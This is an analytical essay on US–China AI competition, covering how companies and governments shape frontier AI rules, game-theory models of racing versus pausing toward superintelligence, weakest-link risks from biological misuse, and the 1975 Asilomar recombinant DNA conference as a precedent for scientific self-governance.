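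This kind of evidence shows who made the argument and what they wanted, but it shows less clearly whether the argument changed any decision. Governor Gavin Newsom did veto SB 1047, but in his veto message he objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. Anthropic also cites the race as a reason to keep chips from China, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell them there. Transformer, the source here, has a stake in the story too, because its main funder, by its own disclosure, is Open Philanthropy under a new name.

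### Is the rivalry real anyway?

Companies did not create the rivalry between the United States and China. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, traces the technological competition to the two countries' opposed preferences about the world order. Realists in international relations go further and expect China's rise to produce rivalry whatever anyone says about it. *Narrating and Practising the US–China "Tech War"* (Bode, Ducci and Lee, 2025) sets out that realist view before offering an alternative in which narratives matter. He and Heeks studied the phrase "AI cold war" and found that state actors and policy commentators had largely shaped the narrative because they saw AI as key to national security. Critics in the same study object that the narrative serves technology companies and defence contractors.

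Decent evidence also suggests that officials believe in the race for their own reasons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes reporters who found Biden's senior staff "unusually blunt in private", where people have less reason to perform, that they calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. Leaders of both parties say similar things in public. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, recall that Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, took up the phrase "Sputnik moment" within days of a DeepSeek release.

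Officials can also recognise when a company is selling something. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) observes that in March 2025 no major technology company dared to suggest giving China the leading American AI hardware, which implies that officials' beliefs limited what companies could ask for.

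Policymakers' sincere beliefs can still come from industry. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and dominated by industry insiders, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked on the commission, later helped establish the 2022 export controls. It is hard to separate the commission's influence on him from his own judgement.

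The evidence best fits the view that companies steered a rivalry officials already believed in. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a stronger claim about a narrower story, in which China is racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He could be right about it even though the two countries do compete over trade, chips and weapons.

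### Companies as rule-makers

Developers wrote most of the detailed rules that now govern frontier models. In a safety framework, a company picks a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it thinks the danger becomes serious. It tests each new model against the threshold and commits to putting certain safeguards in place before it releases, or even further develops, a model that reaches it.

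The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It has "Critical" capability if it could open up new routes, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development. OpenAI chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a careless competitor could lead OpenAI to lower its standards.

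In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it had found that the model was so good at discovering software flaws that hackers could use it to attack critical computer networks. It gave access only to a handful of partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company gave up sales by doing this, and competition did not immediately undo the decision, since OpenAI set up a similar consortium for its own cybersecurity model. But Anthropic restrained only the release and could go on training, and a company loses less by waiting when its competitors have nothing as good. Anthropic also decided which organisations could look for holes in their systems first, which matters a great deal to a bank or hospital that was not on the list. No regulator had to approve the list, but two months later the government took over that kind of decision.

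In late November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better capabilities.

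Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company can evidently choose to slow down even in a race, but doing so alone gives everyone else little extra time. Six weeks is short compared with the American lead over China, though not necessarily compared with the gap between Anthropic and its American competitors. No law prevents Anthropic's board from ending the delay early.

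**Outside evaluators.** Promises like these are more credible if outsiders can look inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

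These arrangements now let a few outsiders see problems before the public does, which reduces the developers' advantage of knowing first. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave. METR works there at Anthropic's invitation and can publish what it finds, but it cannot stop a release.

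### How Washington pushes back

When companies describe AI as a matter of national survival, they give the government a reason to take charge of it. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that describing AI as a race between countries encourages officials to review and license American models as well as to shut foreigners out. Something close to that happened in the summer of 2026.

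Officials had grown more worried about AI and hacking since Anthropic's warning about Mythos. In early June Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Yet within days the administration forbade foreign nationals to use two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI agreed to the administration's request to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration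 had approved, but complained that this should not become "the long-term default".

In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that the administration approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). By the end of the month it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model or whether the White House's review of such models was really voluntary (Hess, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, 2026). Technology companies had bet heavily on Trump regulating AI lightly, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry wished for Biden-style regulation.

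So the American government had something like a licensing system before there was a law to establish one. This let it act quickly, but companies had no published standard to meet, and foreign governments would have had no way to tell what the United States would allow a month later.

Procurement also gives Washington leverage over AI companies. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the military use of Anthropic's models, which the company argued were too unreliable for autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred contractors from using its technology in military work. Washington had previously applied such measures mainly to foreign companies such as Huawei. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge suspended the measure after finding that the company was likely to win. An American company can therefore resist the government, but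 it may need money, lawyers and a judge willing to intervene, and most companies would rather have the contracts. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that describing AI development as a race secures government support for AI companies. The Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion.

The White House has also pressed companies to regulate themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory plan built around independent audits and internal controls. In December the companies agreed deadlines with a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. They are to hire an external auditor and form an internal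 safety-monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by the end of January. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also choose and pay the auditors.

### The bills before Congress

Congress could turn these informal arrangements into law, but it has been slow. By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The proposals have become tougher. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. None of the three main proposals in December would override stronger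 state laws, which the industry had campaigned hard to escape.

All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
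- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

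The SAFE AI Act would do the most to shift power, because the government would no longer depend on companies to find out what their models can do. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which is long enough for a developer to train several new models.

### How the Chinese state controls its companies

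Chinese AI companies have faced what is in practice a licensing system since 2023. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The model's output must uphold "core socialist values". To check this under a 2024 technical standard, the company assembles at least 2,000 test questions and draws a random sample, and the model must answer at least 90 per cent of the sample acceptably.

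The measures give the state firm control over public chatbots, but they exempt research and systems that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without triggering them. The controls also focus most on political speech, while most of the risk of catastrophe comes from other sources.

Beijing has other ways to make a company obey. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before it was due, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them publicly. More recently, officials have told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) reports that, after a wave of overbuilding, Beijing tightened approvals for new computing capacity and began exploring a state-run national cloud to pool and allocate it. If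 Beijing builds one, a developer might have to apply to the state for the chips to train a model. However, the Transformer article finds no concerted effort so far to centralise compute for building human-level AI.

Companies have some influence in China too. Wu (2025) compares the two countries and argues that AI lets private companies embed themselves in public policymaking. Officials need the companies' engineers and presumably rely on what the companies tell them about new models. But a Chinese company that loses an argument with the central government is much less likely than Anthropic was to find a judge who sides with it.

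### Who controls whom

The Chinese state can overrule any AI company in the country, and the companies work within limits it sets. Its weakness is that it has regulated what the public sees more closely than what happens during training.

In the United States, the companies still write most of the detailed rules, and they have helped shape how officials think about China. Since June 2026 the executive branch has shown that it can stop or narrow a release within days. It has mostly used pressure and orders to particular companies, which a court may suspend or a later president may drop. A president could therefore promise Beijing to hold back a particular American model and probably keep the promise. It would be much harder to promise that every American developer will stay within a limit for years until Congress passes something like the December bills.

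## When racing defeats restraint

Even a president who could bind every American developer for years might choose not to. Researchers usually study that choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models leave out most of politics, but they help show how bad a catastrophe would have to be, relative to the value of winning, for a self-interested government to prefer restraint.

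### Trading safety for speed

Most later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the team's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

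In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", so at enmity 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. They look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster at equilibrium is 1 − µ/(enmity × number of teams), or zero if that is negative. Here µ measures how much skill counts relative to recklessness. The chance of disaster rises with more teams, more enmity or a smaller µ.

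What the teams know also matters. Putting µ = 2 into the paper's formulas, so that skill can vary twice as much as precautions, gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

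Knowledge is dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has reason to match them. Say the leader is ahead by d and keeps a safety level of s. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, and its expected gain is then about s − d. If it stays behind, its expected gain is s × (1 − enmity). The leader stays ahead only if the runner-up gains no more by overtaking, so the highest safety level it can keep is s = d/enmity. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

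### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Later authors mostly simplify the problem to two players who each either race or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Neither can then rely on the other's promise to hold back unless someone can enforce it. In a trust game, also called a stag hunt, each player prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each player expects the other to do.

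*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models AI competition between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, each country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any country that slows down for safety becomes less secure. The dilemma follows almost directly from leaving catastrophe out of the formula.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They cut mutual racing to 1 because a race risks catastrophe, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. They then raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation has other benefits, which turns the game into a trust game. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and the last change settles that order. Without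 it, a country does at least as well by racing as by holding back, whatever its rival does. Their result therefore depends on governments gaining something from cooperation besides avoiding a race.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a simpler argument to conclude that the race is a trust game. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, a country prefers joint restraint to building alone once the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + k). With k = 9, the threshold is 10 per cent. The formula omits the harm from losing because the author assumes that if both sides hold back, nobody builds the technology and so nobody loses.

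Even a government that takes extinction seriously may race if it distrusts its rival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) imagine that Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence. An agreement that lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision without changing what either government values.

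### A model with four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put these possibilities into one model. Two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A pausing state in this model puts safety first and can still win, unlike one in the LessWrong post. Four quantities determine what each state does:

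- The capability gap is how far the Frontrunner is ahead, from zero upwards.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states whoever causes it. It can be greater than 1, meaning that a catastrophe is worse than a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can. The larger it is, the less a given advantage decides the outcome.

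Roussel and colleagues assign a 15 per cent probability of losing control to a racing state that wins, and zero to a pausing state that wins. They take the 15 per cent from surveys of researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe of this kind. The 15 per cent is therefore a summary of opinion, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain.

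If a state races while its rival pauses, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^(0.15/σ). At σ = 0.1, this raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent for a state equal to its rival.

Each state then has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one it will pause if its rival pauses, and above the higher one it will pause even if its rival races. Combining the two states' thresholds gives four "worlds":

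- In **preemption**, the only stable outcome is that both race. They may both know that a race could end in ruin, but they fear the other's victory more. This world is largest when the states are nearly level.
- In **trust**, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.
- In **subversion**, the Frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the Laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.
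- In **safe harmony**, both pause, because catastrophe would cost so much that racing is not worth it.

A larger winner's advantage raises the thresholds, while greater uncertainty lowers them because skipping precautions then gives less of an advantage. For equal states with W = 1, raising the uncertainty σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Some of this model's seven authors had already taken a position on racing. Two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Leonard Dung also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*. The algebra is easy to check, though, and the conclusion depends on what governments believe.

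### A simplified example

The following example uses the payoff rules in the paper's appendix, but with two equal states and a rounded figure of 80 per cent for a lone racer's chance of winning. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time. For either state, the expected payoffs are:

| This state | Its rival | Payoff if W = 1 | Payoff if W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.5 | 0.75 |
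| Races | Pauses | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.78 − 0.12C |
| Pauses | Races | 0.2 − 0.12C | 0.54 − 0.12C |
| Races | Races | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.6375 − 0.15C |

When W = 1, a safe loss is worth nothing. A lone racer wins with probability 0.8, and then gets 1 with probability 0.85 and −C with probability 0.15. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.68 − 0.12C. A mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each state, so neither has reason to break it if 0.5 ≥ 0.68 − 0.12C, which means C must be at least 1.5.

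Now suppose both states race. Each wins safely with probability 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent whoever wins. If one state pauses alone, it wins 20 per cent of the time, and the racer causes a catastrophe with probability 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. Pausing alone is better than racing when 0.2 − 0.12C exceeds 0.425 − 0.15C, which happens when C exceeds **7.5**.

Both states race below 1.5 and pause above 7.5. The second threshold is so much higher because a state that pauses alone cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent, while its chance of winning falls from 50 to 20 per cent.

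Between the thresholds, each state does what it expects the other to do. Given the payoffs, at C = 2 a state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 73 per cent chance that its rival will. That minimum falls to 43 per cent at C = 3 and 15 per cent at C = 5, so an agreement has to provide less reassurance when the catastrophe looks worse.

With W = 0.5, a safe loser keeps half the value of a win. By the same comparisons, a pause is stable when 0.12C ≥ 0.03, and racing stops being stable when 0.03C > 0.0975, so the thresholds for C drop to 0.25 and 3.25. In general they are 2.5W − 1 and 8.5W − 1. Besides trying to persuade its rival that the danger is real, a government that wants the rival to pause can therefore try to make losing less frightening, for example by promising to share the benefits.

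Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find much the same pattern in a separate model for RAND, an American research organisation. Two equal countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them will succeed. Both are more likely to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived risks exceed the benefits, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

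### How much depends on the assumptions

The thresholds depend heavily on the 15 per cent risk from racing. If racing carried only a 5 per cent risk and a lone racer still won 80 per cent of the time, the thresholds at W = 1 would be 6.5 and 27.5. A government that trusts its engineers to keep the risk low will see much less reason to pause.

The model also treats each country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president facing an election may have short-term reasons to race even if a pause is better for the country. They also expect that adding more states would shrink the range in which a pause is stable. If American companies count as separate players, they are already racing one another, and a deal with Beijing would not end that race.

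Both governments may race even if they disagree about C or don't know what the other believes. In the example with W = 1, suppose one government puts C at 1 and the other puts it at 5. The first races whatever the other does. The second would join a mutual pause, but if the other races, it expects −0.4 from pausing and −0.325 from racing, so it races too. Scientific evidence that convinces only one government may therefore not change what either does, which is one reason it matters whether both believe the same experts.

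Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build human-level AI could dominate the rest. They suggest that a system at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, and that a rival that is falling behind can steal the model or sabotage the data centre. If they are right, W is well below 1, but if they are wrong, C probably rises along with W. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat every army would also be the worst one to lose control of. A country would most likely get that far ahead through very rapid progress, which would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system.

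Real competitors can change course when they see what the other is doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to the United States and China.

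Their result divides the rate of disaster into three ranges, like the example above. Suppose that a firm's profit grows at rate 2 with its own capability and shrinks at rate 1 with its rival's, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If the rate of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the firms cannot sustain pacing when that rate is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both pacing and all-out racing are stable, and above 1 all-out racing is not. When safety advances at 90 per cent of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less speed.

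Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for long enough can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that knowledge adds to the danger, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react, so they learn only how close the others are. When players can react, each can promise to hold back as long as it sees the other doing the same. An agreement between governments would last for years, giving each side time to react, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide.

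### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race for superintelligence would be dangerous even for the country most likely to win it.

One danger for an American government that provokes a race is that it could lose, since at most one country can come first.

Racing could also lead to war, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack before that happens. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that it would: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons may not prevent an attack, since the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over anyway, also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

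The third danger is that both countries lose control of what they build. A race takes time and people away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next arrives. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree. But much safety research consists of finding out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if competition prevents anyone from stopping when it is.

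If a country's rival will race regardless, then in the worked example with W = 1 the country should race too unless C is above 7.5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what is right if the rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that racing makes a rival more likely to follow. Their argument is the weakest point in the case against racing because it depends on how Beijing would respond to American restraint, which nobody has observed. The Chinese state has so far emphasized using AI widely, which gives the argument some support.

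Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage or even bomb the other's most advanced AI projects. This could hold both back for a while, and unlike an agreement, it doesn't require either to trust the other's promises. But better algorithms would eventually reduce the need for large data centres, and a side that misjudged what its rival was training could launch a missile strike. They leave open whether deterrence is worth the risk, and prefer cooperation.

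### Whether a lead is safer than parity

Some people accept that racing is dangerous but still want the United States to get far ahead. As Rendall and colleagues recount, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that with a "healthy lead," the country could use some of that lead for safety during the most dangerous period and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead, which supports his argument.

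The four-worlds model gives a more mixed answer. Take σ = 0.1 and W = 1, and suppose that the Frontrunner wins 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. Putting those numbers into the appendix's formulas gives three ranges:

- When C is below about 1.4, both race and the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent.
- Between about 1.4 and 3.6, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races. The Laggard wins 38 per cent of the time, so the risk is about 6 per cent.
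- Above about 3.6, both pause, and this is the only stable outcome.

If equal states with the same W and σ trust each other, they can sustain a pause once C reaches 1.59, but racing also remains stable until C reaches 8.86. At C = 3, the risk is 6 per cent when one state has a clear lead. When the states are equal, it is zero if they trust each other and 15 per cent if they don't. At C = 5, a clear lead produces a pause even without trust. A lead can therefore partly substitute for trust, and it helps most where trust is missing.

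A competitor that falls behind in an AI race has reason to gamble on unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect in a repeated game. Unsafe development had a higher payoff in every round, and two players who always chose it would together do worse than two who always chose safe development only if the risk of ruin exceeded about 13 per cent. In the game, ruin affected only the player who incurred it, whereas a real catastrophe would hit both.

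Rendall and colleagues object mainly to Aschenbrenner's assumptions about the leader. China would have to let America build superintelligence without attacking first. Washington would then have to use its advantage for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. An American monopoly could also help someone become a dictator in the United States. In the calculation above, the leader pauses against a racing laggard only if it puts C above about 1.4. That threshold falls as the lead grows, to about zero for a leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning, because such a leader has little to gain from speed.

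### Why biological misuse is different

Governments may compete to build an AI model, but hardly any of them gain when a private group uses it to make a pathogen, so W, in the terms used above, is close to zero. Governments and companies are tempted to be careless because being careful means testing models, refusing customers, releasing later and, for developers of open-weight models, perhaps not releasing the weights at all.

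Economists call this a problem of supplying a "weakest-link" public good. Jack Hirshleifer used the term in 1983 for flood protection on an island where each citizen builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so everyone's protection depends on whoever built least. Scott Barrett later applied the idea to international cooperation, with smallpox as an example. The world could not eradicate the disease until every country had stopped it spreading.

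Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cost each of two countries 1 unit, and that if either country leaves its model unguarded, each suffers 2 units of expected harm from an epidemic. Safeguards are worthwhile if the other country also has them, because they prevent more harm than they cost. If it doesn't, attackers can use its model instead, so safeguards prevent nothing. This is also a trust game, though neither country can gain by being the only one without safeguards. Each needs to know that its efforts won't be wasted, but has little reason to fear that the other will exploit them.

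Biological misuse is difficult to prevent because the capability could come from many developers, including some well behind the frontier, and from open-weight models already released. If 20 developers each had a 95 per cent chance of keeping good safeguards, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that all 20 did so would be only 36 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for two developers. Loss of control also depends on the least careful developer, but Rendall and colleagues note that one country can solve a technical safety problem for everyone by sharing the answer, as when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Safeguards against misuse are harder to share because someone in each country has to keep applying them.

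A pact between the United States and China is probably necessary for biological protection, because their companies make nearly all the leading models, and careful rules in one country would achieve little if the other's developers released equally capable models without safeguards. It may not be enough, though, because a two-country limit on frontier training would not stop developers elsewhere from cheaply matching older models. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation. Those shared risks would give both countries an interest in what third countries release and a reason to help pay for safeguards there, much as richer countries helped pay for smallpox vaccination in poorer ones.

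The comparison with the dikes is a little too gloomy, because an attacker has to get through every layer of defense. A careless developer matters only if its model gives the attacker real help, and the attacker still has to obtain materials and make them work. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can stop someone whom a model has already helped. Each layer is only about as strong as its least careful supplier, so governments that cannot bring every AI developer into an agreement may do better to concentrate on a layer with fewer suppliers.

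## Whether states and firms crowd out governance by scientists

If the American and Chinese governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, scientists whom both trust could help narrow the disagreement. Scientists have occasionally gone further and restrained a technology themselves. The best-known case is the 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). People who want scientists to govern AI often cite the conference as a model.

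### The Asilomar conference of 1975

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz, called Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work. By 1973 a new enzyme had made joining DNA far easier, and scientists at a conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

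In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a new host. The committee also called an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. Nobody could enforce the pause, but Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, gave up experiments he had already started and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for stricter limits.

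Berg chose the roughly 150 scientists who met at Asilomar in February 1975, about 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries. James Watson, who had helped to call for the pause, now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge, promoted biological containment, which means using bacteria and carrier viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described who might have to pay if someone fell ill, and Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved it by lunchtime with four or five votes against.

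The final version, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched the precautions to the estimated risk:

| Risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers could assess accurately and expected to be slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that seemed unlikely to be much more harmful than the originals | Staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
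| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that could cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened hosts and carriers |
| High | Potentially severe harm to staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

Berg and colleagues also listed experiments that nobody should yet attempt at any containment level. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They expected the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved.

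The new NIH committee met right after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in 1976, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia notes, and they were not substantially loosened until the end of 1978.

### Why the rules held

The state made scientific governance possible at Asilomar, because a government agency made the scientists' rules binding. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that every institution receiving NIH money had to comply, and still must. A researcher who ignored the rules put the whole university's grants at risk.

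It also helped that the field was small enough for its leading researchers to meet in one conference centre, and that the people who wrote the rules were restricting their own experiments. The pause lasted only about seven months and covered a narrow range of work, most of which the scientists could then resume using biological containment.

There was also little money at stake, though more than people usually remember. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). The inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the call for the pause. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and a University of California team broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

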